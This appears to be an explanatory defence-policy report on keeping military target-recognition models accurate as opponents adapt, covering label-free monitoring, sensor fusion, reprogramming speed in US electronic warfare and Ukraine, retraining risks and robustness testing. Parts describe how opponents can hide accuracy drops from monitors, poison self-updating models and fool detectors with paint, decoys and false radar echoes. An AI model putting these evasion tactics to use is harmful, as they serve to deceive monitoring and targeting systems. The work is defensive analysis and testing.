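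A monitor without labels cannot detect some changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) changed only the true outcomes in a set of loan records. Every label-free measure stayed exactly the same because the monitors used only the inputs and the model's answers, which had not changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that fraudsters can exploit this by changing their methods while keeping the overall pattern of inputs the same. An army could do the same by parking perfect decoys where its launchers used to stand and moving the real ones indoors.

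### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate the accuracy itself. The simplest treats the model's average confidence as its accuracy, so 90% confidence means an estimated error of 10%. Garg and colleagues proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift, but they also proposed a better one. Suppose a model misclassified 5% of its test images, and 5% of all the test images had a confidence below 0.7. If 20% of new images fall below 0.7, the method estimates an error of 20%. In their experiments with photographs and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

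It did much worse on radar. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, used coastal radar recordings of ships and buoys, made over three days in changing seas off Shandong, China. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated each detector's error on the other 70. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error, weighting severe and mild failures equally.

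| Method | Target or no target | Four target types or none |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold | 27.1 points | 31.8 points |
| Comparison with training labels | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| The same comparison, with a threshold | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

The confidence-based estimates were least accurate when the detector was performing worst, because it still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Users relying on these estimates would have seen little cause for concern when the detector most needed retraining.

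The better methods, from Zang and colleagues, compare the detector's answers with the mix of labels in the training data. Suppose half of the training echoes contained a target, but in rough seas the detector reports targets in only 20% of new echoes. If half of the new echoes still contain one, at least 30% of the answers must be wrong, even if the detector gives them high probabilities. The full method calculates the smallest total change to the detector's probabilities that would restore the original mix.

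The method assumes that targets are about as common as before, which is reasonable for a change in the weather, but an opponent can change how common they are. If the opponent actually withdraws launchers, the method reports a failure that hasn't happened. If the opponent brings out 100 repainted launchers and leaves 100 old ones in view, the number of reports hardly changes and the method detects no failure. Failures are also hard to detect when targets are rare. With one launcher per 1,000 images, missing every launcher adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall error, far less than the 2.2 points by which even the best method was off.

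*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, a 2025 paper, describes a way to estimate a detector's accuracy from the boxes it draws. The method uses images that the researchers corrupted to varying degrees to learn how measurable signs of good performance in the output relate to accuracy. That may work well for blur or noise, but an opponent's new camouflage may affect the boxes differently. The method also has little to measure when the detector draws no box around a launcher.

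### Sensors that disagree

Painting a launcher a different colour has little effect on its radar echo. If a radar and a camera cover the same place at about the same time, and only the radar detects a launcher, analysts have a reason to recheck the photograph. Users can notice a possible failure this way within hours, but only where the coverage overlaps.

Disagreements between sensors can also give a rough measure of recall. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by trapping twice and counting how many animals are caught both times. Suppose radar finds 80 launchers that analysts confirm, and the camera's detector finds 45 of those 80. The detector's recall is then about 45 / 80 = 56%, even though nobody knows the total number of launchers.

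The estimate is sound only if the two sensors miss launchers independently. Suppose 100 launchers stand in the open, where each sensor finds 90%, and another 100 are in sheds, where neither finds any. The camera will detect about 90% of the launchers that the radar finds, so its recall appears to be 90% when it is 45%. An opponent can therefore keep the estimate from revealing the problem by putting launchers under a roof, or by moving them when only one sensor is overhead.

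Zhang and colleagues use a fatal car accident to show how several sensors can fail together. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two of its three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time. Frequent changes in classification can be a warning that the software cannot reliably identify an object, if someone records them.

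### Checking the unflagged images

People can look for misses directly by opening images in which the software found nothing. Suppose analysts cut the imagery into small tiles, and one unflagged tile in 10,000 hides a launcher. If they choose n tiles at random, the chance of finding at least one launcher is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 30,000. At ten seconds a tile, one analyst would need 83 hours, or two working weeks, to check that many. The figure of 30,000 assumes that the analyst recognises every launcher. If the analyst recognises 84% of them, as human analysts did in the American military tests, n rises to about 35,700.

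Finding one missed launcher wouldn't show that the detector has become obsolete, because a good detector misses some too. Suppose there are 4.4 million tiles and 1,000 launchers. At 56% recall, the detector misses 440 launchers, or one in every 10,000 tiles. At 95% recall, it misses 50, or one in every 88,000 tiles, and a check of 30,000 tiles would still have a 29% chance of finding at least one. Finding two or more would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is about 5% at 95% recall and 80% at 56%.

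Analysts can check fewer tiles by looking where launchers are likely to be, such as near known bases and on roads wide enough for them. If one unflagged tile in 200 at these sites hides a launcher, checking about 600 tiles takes an hour and 40 minutes and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

But the list of likely sites is based on the opponent's past behaviour. If nine-tenths of the missed launchers have moved away from these sites, the rate there drops to one in 2,000 and analysts need to check about 6,000 tiles. If all of them have moved, checking the old sites will find none, and the clean result will look reassuring. Analysts who searched for Iraqi uranium plants by looking for security fences would have missed Tarmiya, which had no fence of its own.

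As a compromise, an agency with time to check 30,000 tiles could choose half from likely sites and half at random from everywhere. The random half alone would have a 78% chance of including a launcher at the original rate of one per 10,000 tiles, wherever the opponent had put them. But random checks can't reveal a launcher that is indoors or under a net good enough to fool the analyst as well.

### Ground truth from other sources

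Reliable information may eventually arrive from outside the imagery, such as when a launcher fires, troops capture one, an inspector enters a building or someone posts a photograph. Analysts can then check stored images of the place to see whether the software missed what was there. This can expose any kind of failure, including those caused by deception that no sensor or analyst detected.

The time users take to notice varies greatly. Photographs of the first zebra-striped trucks soon appeared on social media, while Iraq's calutrons stayed hidden for most of a decade. Zang and colleagues explain that labelling radar echoes usually requires manual checks, confirmation from several sources or later analysis, because the targets don't cooperate.

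*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured how delays in learning the true outcomes affect an alarm based on them. In a simulated mental health application, a classifier's precision, the share of its positive reports that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without the true outcomes gave a reliable signal. When the outcomes were available immediately, the alarm based on them went off soon after the decline began. A one-week delay in the outcomes delayed the alarm by several simulation steps. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health, the alarm never went off before the simulation ended.

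An opponent can lengthen the delay by keeping the new equipment away from places where it might be photographed or captured, or by saving it for an important moment, as with a wartime reserve mode. The information that gets out is a biased sample, because launchers that fire or break down on a public road are more likely to be seen than those still in hiding.

### How long does noticing take?

Zhang and colleagues describe the time needed to detect a threat to a military AI system as "highly variable", depending on luck and on how often people make spot checks, or on statistical alerts. This is a judgement informed by the history of electronic warfare, and they give no measured times.

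Luck can play a large part in how soon a review finds a hidden launcher. If analysts check 1,000 random tiles a day and one in 10,000 hides a launcher, they will find the first one after ten days on average. But they have a 10% chance of finding it on the first day and a 5% chance of still looking after 30 days. Checking twice as many tiles a day halves the average wait.

Official guidance lets agencies choose their own methods. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Pentagon staff, calls for operators to monitor fielded systems for data drift, collect user feedback and reassess the systems at regular intervals. It doesn't specify how often to do this or which tests to use.

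Quick detection can also discourage an opponent from making a change at all. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the other side could spot each new version within a few days.

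## How fast can a fielded system be brought up to date?

The update cycle begins when somebody notices that the opponent has changed its launchers and ends when users have the corrected software. Developers collect pictures of the changed launchers, label them, retrain the model and test it again. An official then approves the new version, and technicians distribute and install it.

Public sources seldom report how long these steps take for software that recognises objects in images. They cover this much more fully for electronic warfare, the contest over radar and radio signals, because air forces have been updating their recognition systems since the Cold War.

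### Updating a library of radar signals

An aircraft's warning system identifies radars by matching their signals to entries in a library. Each entry has to cover a range of values, because radars vary a little and receivers measure imperfectly. Suppose the entry for the missile radar in the earlier example accepts frequencies from 9.2 to 9.4 gigahertz and intervals of 380 to 420 microseconds between pulses. The radar's usual signal, at 9.3 gigahertz and 400 microseconds, matches the entry, but its wartime reserve mode, at 9.6 gigahertz and 300 microseconds, falls outside both ranges.

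The US Air Force keeps its entries in mission data files. *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force's EMSO wing* (2026), an article from the American military's media service, DVIDS, describes these files as digital libraries for identifying and countering threats. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, based at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, updates more than 70 kinds of system.

*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 2024) explains how a new signal leads to an update. After an aircraft lands, its crew's base sends the sensor recordings to a reprogramming centre in the United States. Engineers there work out what has changed and whether it matters enough to justify a new file. If it does, they rebuild the file and send it to the units. Different aircraft need files in different formats, so one new radar mode can require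 many new files.

The engineers need to add a separate, narrow entry for the new mode rather than widen the old one. An entry covering 9.2 to 9.7 gigahertz and 290 to 420 microseconds would match both modes of the missile radar, but it would also match a harmless ship's radar at 9.5 gigahertz and 350 microseconds, so pilots would get missile warnings near every such ship. The engineers still have to check the new entry against the rest of the library.

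### From quarterly updates to three hours

Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that an update could take weeks to months during the Cold War, because the signal had to go to a laboratory and the fix had to come back. Updates later came on a schedule, which Colonel Larry Fenner, who took over the Spectrum Warfare Wing in July 2024, described as "maybe annually or semi-annually". His predecessor, Colonel Joshua Koslov, said that F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers got new files every quarter.

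Koslov set a much shorter target in September 2023. He wanted new files to reach units worldwide within three hours of American pilots detecting a new threat, according to Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). He called this a "moonshot" and meant it only for the most dangerous threats. The target was conceivable because engineers can now change many radars, jammers and radios by loading new code, where they once had to modify the hardware.

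Moving the data was an obstacle. Koslov expected terabytes of recordings and said there was no way to get them back from the front that fast. A link that carries 100 megabits a second needs

8,000,000 megabits / 100 = 80,000 seconds

to send one terabyte, or about 22 hours. Sending it in one hour would take a link 22 times as fast, and an enemy would be trying to jam it.

An updated file can also reach a base and go unused. At a recent Red Flag, a large air combat exercise, a unit of older fighters met a simulated threat that was missing from its files and "lost" several aircraft. The intelligence staff sent the data to Eglin, which returned a new file in time for the next mission. But the unit didn't know the file had arrived, so it flew without it and "lost" aircraft again. It loaded the file before the following day's mission, a day later than it could have, and suffered no such losses.

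Some systems can't receive updates remotely. Koslov said that whether technicians would have to plug something in depends on the system (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). He favoured doing the analysis at a few central sites, so that a fix for one unit would reach the whole force. Fenner has since considered placing some reprogramming staff closer to the fighting, in case an enemy cuts the flow of data.

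Approval also takes time, and shortening it means accepting more risk. *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, an article from about early 2023 by Aronson, one of the wing's public affairs officers, describes a risk matrix for weighing speed against a full technical review. With the matrix, engineers can tell commanders what risk they would run by using a less thoroughly checked file, and the commanders can decide whether the threat justifies that risk.

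The wing first tested its wartime speed in an internal exercise called Rapid Raven, announced in March 2024. Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1* reports that the exercise simulated round-the-clock operations and began with an emergency request for new files to deal with a complex new transmitter. The planners chose threats in several frequency bands so that most of the wing's systems would need reprogramming.

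Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours* quotes Koslov as saying in June that more than half of the systems were "near or underneath" his deadline. He credited most of the gain to better procedures. The result is a big improvement on quarterly updates, but his figure may include systems that only came near the deadline, and the Air Force hasn't published the times, so it's unclear how many met it. The exercise also began with a request for an update, so it didn't test how long people would take to notice the new signal.

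Fenner wants to beat three hours but declined to name a new target, because people who reach a number tend to think they have done enough, he told DefenseScoop (*'We can go faster' on EW reprogramming, Air Force spectrum warfare commander*, 2024). By October 2024, one of his squadrons had halved the time it took to produce files for the Marine Corps' F-35 fighters, which "cut days off" the work. If half the old time came to days, the remaining half did too, so routine production of F-35 files was still far from three hours, though an emergency file might have been quicker.

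In September 2025, Fenner reported that the wing had halved reprogramming time for waveforms in some cases. These waveforms are signals that American forces transmit to disrupt enemy systems, so the figure is of little use for judging how fast recognition can be updated. When the general in charge of Air Combat Command visited in March 2026, staff showed him the "meticulous" work of checking mission data files, but the published account gives no times.

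### Ten days to notice, three hours to repair

How much a fast repair helps depends on how often the opponent changes and how long the change goes unnoticed. If every change is new to the system and every repair works fully, the share of time for which the system is outdated is

(time to notice + time to repair) / time between changes

Suppose the opponent changes something every 30 days. If users notice at once and the repair takes three hours, the system is outdated for 3 of every 720 hours, or 0.4% of the time. If they need ten days to notice, it is outdated 34% of the time.

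| Time to notice | Time to repair | Share of time outdated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | 0.4% |
| 10 days | 3 hours | 34% |
| 5 days | 3 hours | 17% |
| 10 days | 7 days | 57% |
| 10 days | 20 days or more | 100% |

When a change takes ten days to notice, halving the repair time from three hours to 90 minutes would lower the outdated share by only 0.2 percentage points, while halving the time to notice would lower it by almost 17. In the last row, each repair arrives only as the opponent makes its next change, so the system is always out of date.

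Updating on a fixed schedule also works badly. Suppose developers release an update every 90 days that covers everything the opponent has done so far, and the opponent makes a change every 30 days. Each release then stays current for 15 days on average, so the system is outdated for 75 of every 90 days, or 83% of the time.

The launcher detector finds 95% of launchers when it is current and 56% after the opponent has repainted 60% of them. If it is outdated 34% of the time, its average recall is about 82%. This average can be misleading because the opponent decides when to act. An air force that saves a reserve mode for the opening night of a war can fly all its most important attacks before even a three-hour repair is ready. Koslov's stated aim was to have the fix in place by the second night.

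Updating a system sooner can also make an opponent's change not worth its cost. In the earlier example, striped paint cost $200 per truck and saved the army $1,000 a month. If noticing the paint and repairing the system take ten days in total, the paint saves about $330 before it stops working, which is more than it cost. If they take five days, it saves about $170 and the army loses money.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon pay for support teams that can quickly detect, identify and respond to threats to its AI systems. Such teams could shorten both the time it takes to notice a problem and the time it takes to repair it.

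### Why images take longer

A new radar signal is relatively easy to learn from. A radar that sends a pulse every 300 microseconds sends about 3,300 a second, so an aircraft in its beam for ten seconds receives about 33,000. Engineers may be able to measure the new frequency and pulse interval from a single recording. They can then add an entry to the library without changing the others.

To update an image model, developers have to train it on pictures of the new launcher rather than add an entry for it. They need enough pictures to show the launcher from different directions, in different light and against different backgrounds. Ten pictures taken on one afternoon add little more than one would, because they are nearly identical.

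Shaya's radar networks learned each vehicle type from 230 images. If satellites supply two usable images a day of a new launcher, collecting 230 takes 115 days, while labelling them at one minute each takes less than four hours. More people or faster computers would hardly shorten the cycle, because the developers spend nearly all of it waiting for the launcher to appear.

Models that have already learned from large general collections may need fewer labelled examples, as Pierson points out. Suppose 30 are enough, so that collecting them takes only 15 days. The developers also need other pictures to test the retrained model. To measure a recall of 95% to within five percentage points either way, they need about

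4 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² = 76

test images, which take another 38 days to collect. If they settle for 20, they wait ten days, but the margin grows to roughly ten points. A fast update for rare equipment thus has to rely on a rough test.

Pierson thinks the problem is worst in targeting, because labels for exact types need constant updating as the opponent brings in new variants and camouflage. Many people can label a truck, but telling a T-72 from a T-90 under netting takes a specialist, who also has other work to do.

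### Retraining in Ukraine

Ukraine gets many more examples than a peacetime intelligence agency because its sensors record Russian equipment in action every day. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research organisation CSIS based largely on interviews with officials and companies, gives one of the few published figures for how long it takes to collect examples. The figure is for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones, missiles and aircraft by their sound.

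When a new type of weapon appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough examples to train its model. It then updates the software on all the listening stations remotely. The stations cover about 20,000 square kilometres, so a new drone that Russia uses regularly will pass many microphones. Recording enough examples of a weapon that flew only once a month would take far longer. If a new type appeared every 30 days and the team noticed it at once, a week's delay would leave the system outdated for 23% of the time.

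In 2022 a team of Ukrainian volunteers, later part of the defence ministry and known as Avengers, collected and labelled footage from fixed cameras along main roads. It used this footage to train image-recognition models to follow Russian columns. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, vehicles stopped moving freely along most of these roads and the models became less useful. The team then had to rebuild its approach around drone footage, in which the angles, resolution and size of the objects all varied.

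Avengers responded by building a system for repeated retraining. It wrote common labelling rules and assembled a large shared dataset, and developers can use the part that suits a particular drone or camera. It keeps a separate collection for testing, which includes vehicles in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. CSIS reports that small models built for one kind of footage were much more accurate than a single large one. They also run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly.

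Access to secret data is the part of the system most relevant to other countries. A vetted drone company can request footage that matches its product, for instance in flight altitude and camera type. It then improves its model by training it inside the ministry's protected computing environment, so the ministry keeps control of the footage and the sensitive data is not exposed.

CSIS describes frequent retraining in response to decoys and camouflage but doesn't say how long it takes for image models or report accuracy before and after. Hardware can also cause delays. Fitting one Ukrainian company's recognition module to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month.

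The practice had not spread throughout the force by mid-2025 either. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, found that neither side was yet using AI-equipped drones at scale, and that Ukraine reportedly lacked computing power and people with AI experience. The stripes that appeared on Russian trucks a year later suggest that such drones had become a more serious threat by then, but they don't show how quickly Ukraine retrains the drones.

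### Secrecy and approval in American agencies

Pierson describes a very different situation in American intelligence, as of January 2026. Images useful for training are scattered across organisations and levels of secrecy, and moving them between levels is slow. Classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain models as opponents adapt. An analyst may therefore have a clear image of a repainted launcher while the people who could correct the detector aren't allowed to see it.

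The update must then be approved. Pierson writes that agencies buy AI as if it were finished software, so the approved version stays the same while equipment and surroundings change. She gives no typical waiting time, but if approval takes 60 days and the opponent makes a change every 30, the opponent will have made two more changes by the time the update reaches users.

She proposes approving the update process along with the model. The original authorisation would cover retraining, new versions and monitoring, so developers wouldn't need a new review for each update. She also wants shared facilities where agencies label new images, retrain models and test them on several kinds of sensor. American forces have updated models faster under pressure. For example, suppliers retrained Maven's models on images of the Russian column near Kyiv in 2022.

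Secrecy matters because leaked training images would help an opponent find the detector's blind spots. Review matters because a targeting model that confuses a school bus with a military one can get people killed. Ukraine's protected environment addresses much of the risk of leaks, because developers can use footage there without taking it away. Each new version still has to be tested, but an agency can agree on the tests and passing scores before a crisis, so that officials then only have to check the results.

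However, agencies can't copy everything Ukraine does. Even with no secrecy rules and instant approval, developers would still have to wait for pictures of a launcher that leaves its shed twice a month. Pierson's reforms would speed up the steps between an analyst's first good picture and a corrected model, but they would do little to reduce the time it takes to get enough pictures.

### What a hurried update can break

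An update can make a system worse at recognising older equipment. A neural network uses the same set of numbers to recognise all its classes, and training on new examples changes those numbers. If developers train the network only on a new launcher, it may become worse at finding the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a rushed update raises recall on repainted launchers from 30% to 95% but lowers it on launchers in the old paint from 95% to 70%. Whether this helps depends on how many launchers the opponent has repainted.

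| Share repainted | Recall before the update | Recall after it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 85% |
| 20% | 82% | 75% |

The update does more harm than good if the opponent has repainted less than about 28% of its launchers. Users often won't know that share, because they estimate it with the same faulty detector. The opponent could also go back to the old paint, just as the simulated spammers went back to earlier tactics when each new filter learned only from the latest mail.

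Adding new pictures to the old ones still leaves some risks. If developers have woodland pictures of only the new launcher, the retrained model may label every launcher in a wood as the new one, much as Shaya's network favoured the vehicle types it had already seen from the test angle.

Rerunning the old test would reveal much of the damage. Software engineers call this regression testing, which means checking that a new version still does what the previous one did. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a report by the Pentagon's test office on the year to September 2025, describes a case where this testing was inadequate. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports on one new version of the F-35's software, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

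That version was due for release in March 2023 and still hadn't reached the fleet by the end of September 2025. The developers had planned three iterations but needed at least 13. The F-35's software does far more than recognise objects, so these delays don't predict how long a launcher detector would take. But they show that fixing new faults can take much longer than planned.

The developers can quickly check whether an updated detector still recognizes the original launchers, because they have the original 1,000 test images and a computer can run the new model on all of them in minutes. Checking whether the model works on the new launcher takes longer, because test images of it are scarce.

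### Models that update themselves

Against some opponents, even three hours may be too slow. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study by Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), examines the Air Force's reprogramming system. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *RAND Report Highlights Need for Software Upgrades to USAF's Electronic Warfare Integrated*, they found that the software needs to process intelligence within seconds or minutes to respond effectively to advanced threats. A process that sends recordings to Florida and waits for engineers cannot work that fast.

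One alternative is equipment that analyses a new signal and reprograms itself during the mission. Koslov considered this "pretty far away" in 2023. At the end of 2024 Fenner was still looking for a tool that would just pick out unfamiliar signals automatically, ideally in flight so that engineers could start work before the aircraft landed. He had seen nothing that convinced him.

Image models can already adjust themselves in use through test-time adaptation, the approach behind Ren and colleagues' text detector. In one version, the model treats its more confident answers as if they were correct labels and changes its settings to match. Nobody has to collect and label examples first, so the correction can begin with the first new images.

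Training a model on its own answers works best when most of them are still right. Snow may lower the detector's confidence in launchers without changing most of its answers, and training on those answers helps it adjust. But if the opponent repaints 100 launchers and the model classifies 70 of them as lorries, it will train on 70 wrong labels and 30 right ones, and may become more confident that vehicles with the new paint are lorries.

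An opponent can also exploit a model that keeps learning from the inputs it receives. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) showed with everyday photographs that an attacker who controls some of those inputs can make the model misjudge others, while its answers as a whole still look normal. An army controls how its own vehicles look, so it always supplies some of the data a self-updating detector learns from. It is less clear whether an army could use this in the field, because the experiments gave the attacker a copy of the original model and digital control over some of the inputs.

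Self-updating models also make approval harder. If an official approves a detector because it achieved 95% recall in a test, that result applies only to the version tested, and the detector may behave differently a week later. Developers can store each day's changes, run the new version on the old test images and install it only if it passes. Users then wait up to a day for a correction, and the test will still miss any error that affects only the new equipment.

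## Which designs and tests hold up longer?

A detector that is hard to fool needs fewer updates, which matters when each update may have to wait months for enough pictures. Developers can make a detector harder to fool by relying on features that opponents can't easily change, such as a launcher's size, heat, weight on the ground or support vehicles.

### Features that are costly to change

Two hypothetical detectors give points for features of a launcher and report any object that scores at least five. The points and costs below are invented.

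| Feature | Points in detector A | Points in detector B | Opponent's cost to hide or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 6 | 1 | $200 |
| Outline | 2 | 2 | $2,000 |
| Support vehicles nearby | 1 | 3 | $50,000 |
| Length | 1 | 4 | $500,000 |

Both detectors give an unaltered launcher ten points, so an ordinary test would not show a difference between them. But $200 of paint lowers the launcher's score to four in detector A. To get the same drop in detector B, the opponent has to repaint the launcher, cover it with a net and keep its support vehicles away, which costs $52,200.

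Training determines which features a neural network uses, so developers can't set them directly. They can still influence the result, for example by randomly recolouring the launchers in the training images so that colour no longer helps identify them. But discarding information can also reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every picture before classifying it, crafted attacks became much less effective, but the model's accuracy fell by 20 percent.

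Another suggestion is to train a model to recognise vehicles that take up very little of the image, so that a pattern computed to fool it has to be enormous to have any effect. This makes such patterns harder to use, but opponents can still hide a vehicle in an ordinary shed.

A feature that is hard to hide may be easy to fake:

| Feature | Hiding it | Faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Hard without a building or a large cover | Easy with wood or an inflatable |
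| Heat | Hard while the engine runs | Easy with a heater |
| Weight on the ground | Hard on soft soil, easy on concrete | Hard without a heavy vehicle |
| Support vehicles | Possible, but the launcher may be less ready to fire | Takes more vehicles or more decoys |

A detector that relies on size and heat may miss few launchers but report many decoys. Weight is the best feature for telling launchers from decoys, but a satellite can't weigh a vehicle, so software has to look for signs of weight such as ruts, which are small and can wash away in rain. Opponents who care enough can also remove supporting clues, as Iraq did when it buried the power cables at Tarmiya.

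### Combining sensors

Combining sensors forces the opponent to change several features at once. Take the camera detector whose recall fell to 56% after the repainting, and add a radar detector that finds 80% of launchers whatever their colour. If the two miss launchers independently, and the system reports anything that either one detects, recall is

1 − (0.44 × 0.20) = 91%

If the system reports only what both sensors detect, recall is 0.56 × 0.80 = 45%. Decoys are then harder to build because they have to fool both sensors, but a launcher needs to hide from only one. If the system reports what either sensor detects, a decoy needs to fool only one, and the false alarms of both sensors add up.

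Zhang and colleagues favour combining cameras, radar and radio receivers, arguing that a printed pattern wouldn't fool a radar or a receiver. They didn't measure how well a combined system performs. Their main evidence is the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, where a majority vote among the sensors would have failed. They recommend software that keeps a running record of each object and matches new detections to it, even when the sensors disagree about what it is.

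Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Zhang and colleagues cite the accident investigators' finding that the changed software would have prevented the collision. The case is good evidence for keeping those positions, but nobody was trying to deceive the car's sensors.

During the war in Ukraine, Russia painted several warships of its Black Sea Fleet in a pattern that makes their length and shape hard to judge in ordinary satellite photographs. On the frigate Admiral Makarov, the fleet's flagship, the crew blacked out the bow and the helicopter deck. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* suggests that software may be easier to mislead than a person, because software may identify a ship by its length and shape. For instance, if dark paint hid 15 metres at each end of a 125-metre ship,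 the software would measure 95 metres and might assign the ship to a smaller class.

The image analysis company Satim ran its recognition software on a radar satellite image of Sevastopol, and the software distinguished the classes of ships that other sources had shown to be camouflaged. The article reports an accuracy of over 90%, but that figure comes from Satim, which sells the software, and the article doesn't say how many ships or images it covers. The demonstration supports the claim that the camouflage paint doesn't defeat radar recognition, but it is weak evidence for the exact accuracy.

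The ships' crews had changed only how the ships looked in camera images. A year earlier, Russia had placed barges with radar reflectors near ports and bridges to disrupt radar images. Naval News reports general agreement that this didn't work, and Russia gave it up. Opponents could deceive radar more effectively. According to Zhang and colleagues, a metal reflector one foot wide can produce as strong an echo as an object of 500 square metres. Opponents can also transmit false echoes that add false objects to the radar image, though this requires tracking the radar very accurately.

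Decoys can also fool several sensors at once, as some Ukrainian ones are meant to do. Each added sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive, so the benefit of adding sensors depends on whether the decoy still costs less than the attack on it.

### Flagging any change

Change detection can flag new types of equipment without identifying them, but it produces more alerts. Suppose software checks 5,000 sites a day, and ordinary activity changes 4% of them. Analysts would get 200 alerts a day, which would take ten hours to check at three minutes each. A launcher detector that raises a false alarm at 0.2% of the sites would give them only ten, but it might miss a new type of launcher.

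An agency can reduce analysts' workload by using change detection at sites where little normally happens. If 0.5% of 1,000 remote sites change on a given day, analysts have five alerts to check. The opponent may respond by moving its launchers to a busy port or lorry park, where change means little. It can also stage activity at the quiet sites, although that uses fuel and crew time.

The software can also miss very gradual changes if it compares each image only with the previous day's. Comparing it with images from a month and a year ago as well would catch slow construction, but would also flag crop growth and new roofs more often.

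The case for change detection rests more on how it works than on published trials against an opponent. It complements a detector that identifies types of object, because the two fail for different reasons. The type detector may miss an unfamiliar launcher in an empty field, but change detection may still flag it. In a crowded lorry park, a familiar launcher may be lost among other changes but still be recognised by the type detector.

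### Keeping spare models in reserve

Developers could train several models, field one and keep the others secret until an opponent steals or defeats it. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this with their classifier of everyday pictures. In their version, developers split the training data into equal parts and train a separate model on each. If they learn that someone has stolen the fielded model, they replace it with another, so the thief's exact copy no longer matches the model in use.

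The weakness is that each model learns from less data. Against an attacker with no inside knowledge, three models, each trained on a third of the pictures, kept only 10–12% accuracy, compared with 18% for the single model and 10% for guessing.

Their results allow a rough estimate of when splitting pays. If an attacker steals the single model, its accuracy falls to 8%. With a probability p of theft, its expected accuracy under attack is

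18 − 10p

percent. A split model gives about 11% if developers notice a theft and replace the model at once. The two are equal when p is 0.7, so in this experiment splitting pays only if theft is more likely than not by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that it may be advisable only when such an attack is highly likely.

A spare model of the same kind offers little protection against paint or nets. Models trained on similar pictures tend to share weaknesses, which is why attackers could do so much damage after practising on a substitute. A spare that uses a different sensor or different features would be more useful, and developers could build it without dividing their training images.

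### Human analysts

According to Naval News, the Russian ships' paint is unlikely to fool an experienced analyst who has time to study the image, but it will probably slow analysts down and make them less certain, especially when they are trying to locate the whole fleet. For example, an analyst who needs two minutes a ship can identify 30 ships in an hour, but if the paint raises that to six minutes, 20 of them will remain unidentified.

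People can also reason about an object they have never seen. An analyst may work out that a striped vehicle is a truck from its wheels, its load and the convoy around it. This is an advantage over a classifier with a fixed list of names, but only if the analyst opens the picture and considers the right possibilities, as Western analysts failed to do with Iraq's calutrons.

### What-if tests

Biggio and colleagues propose a way to test a design before fielding it. The designers first write down what the opponent wants, knows and can change. They then work out the opponent's best attack, alter the test data accordingly and measure how much accuracy the system loses.

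Each part has to be specific. For knowledge, the designers state whether the opponent has the training data, the list of features, the type of model, the model's settings or feedback on its answers. For means, they state which features the opponent can alter, by how much, and in what share of the examples. For a launcher detector, the designers might write: "The opponent wants its launchers to go unreported, knows that satellites photograph them but has no access to the software, and can spend $2,000 on each launcher."

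In their spam example, the filters add up word scores, and a simulated spammer may change up to n words in each message. The spammer ranks all the possible changes by how much each one lowers the total score, then makes them in order, starting with the largest reduction.

Repeating this for every message and every value of n gives a curve of each filter's accuracy as the opponent's effort increases. The designers can then choose the filter whose accuracy falls most slowly, even if all the filters are equally accurate at first.

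Developers could draw the same curve for the two imaginary launcher detectors, with dollars in place of words. Detector A would fail at $200 and detector B at $52,200. The curve's accuracy would depend on the list of changes and prices used to draw it, and no simulation will include everything a real opponent might try.

Simulation can also overstate the opponent's strength, as with the printed patterns, which worked far better on a computer than outdoors. Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published attacks at all, and suspect the original researchers had picked their best examples. They therefore advise the Pentagon to repeat attacks itself, in simulation or physically, before deciding which ones matter.

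In search-based testing, a program varies the conditions in a simulator to find combinations that make the system fail. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, recommends this method for defence and rates the tools at 5 to 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale. It lists adding jamming, false signals and blocked sensors as next steps, and these are the conditions an opponent is most likely to create.

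### Testing on later data

Developers can also test a detector on changes that have already happened, as the malware researchers did. For example, they might have five years of launcher images, with a new paint scheme that appears in the fifth. If they split the images at random, most pictures of the new paint end up in the training set and the detector may score 95%. If they train on the first four years and test on the fifth, recall may be 56%.

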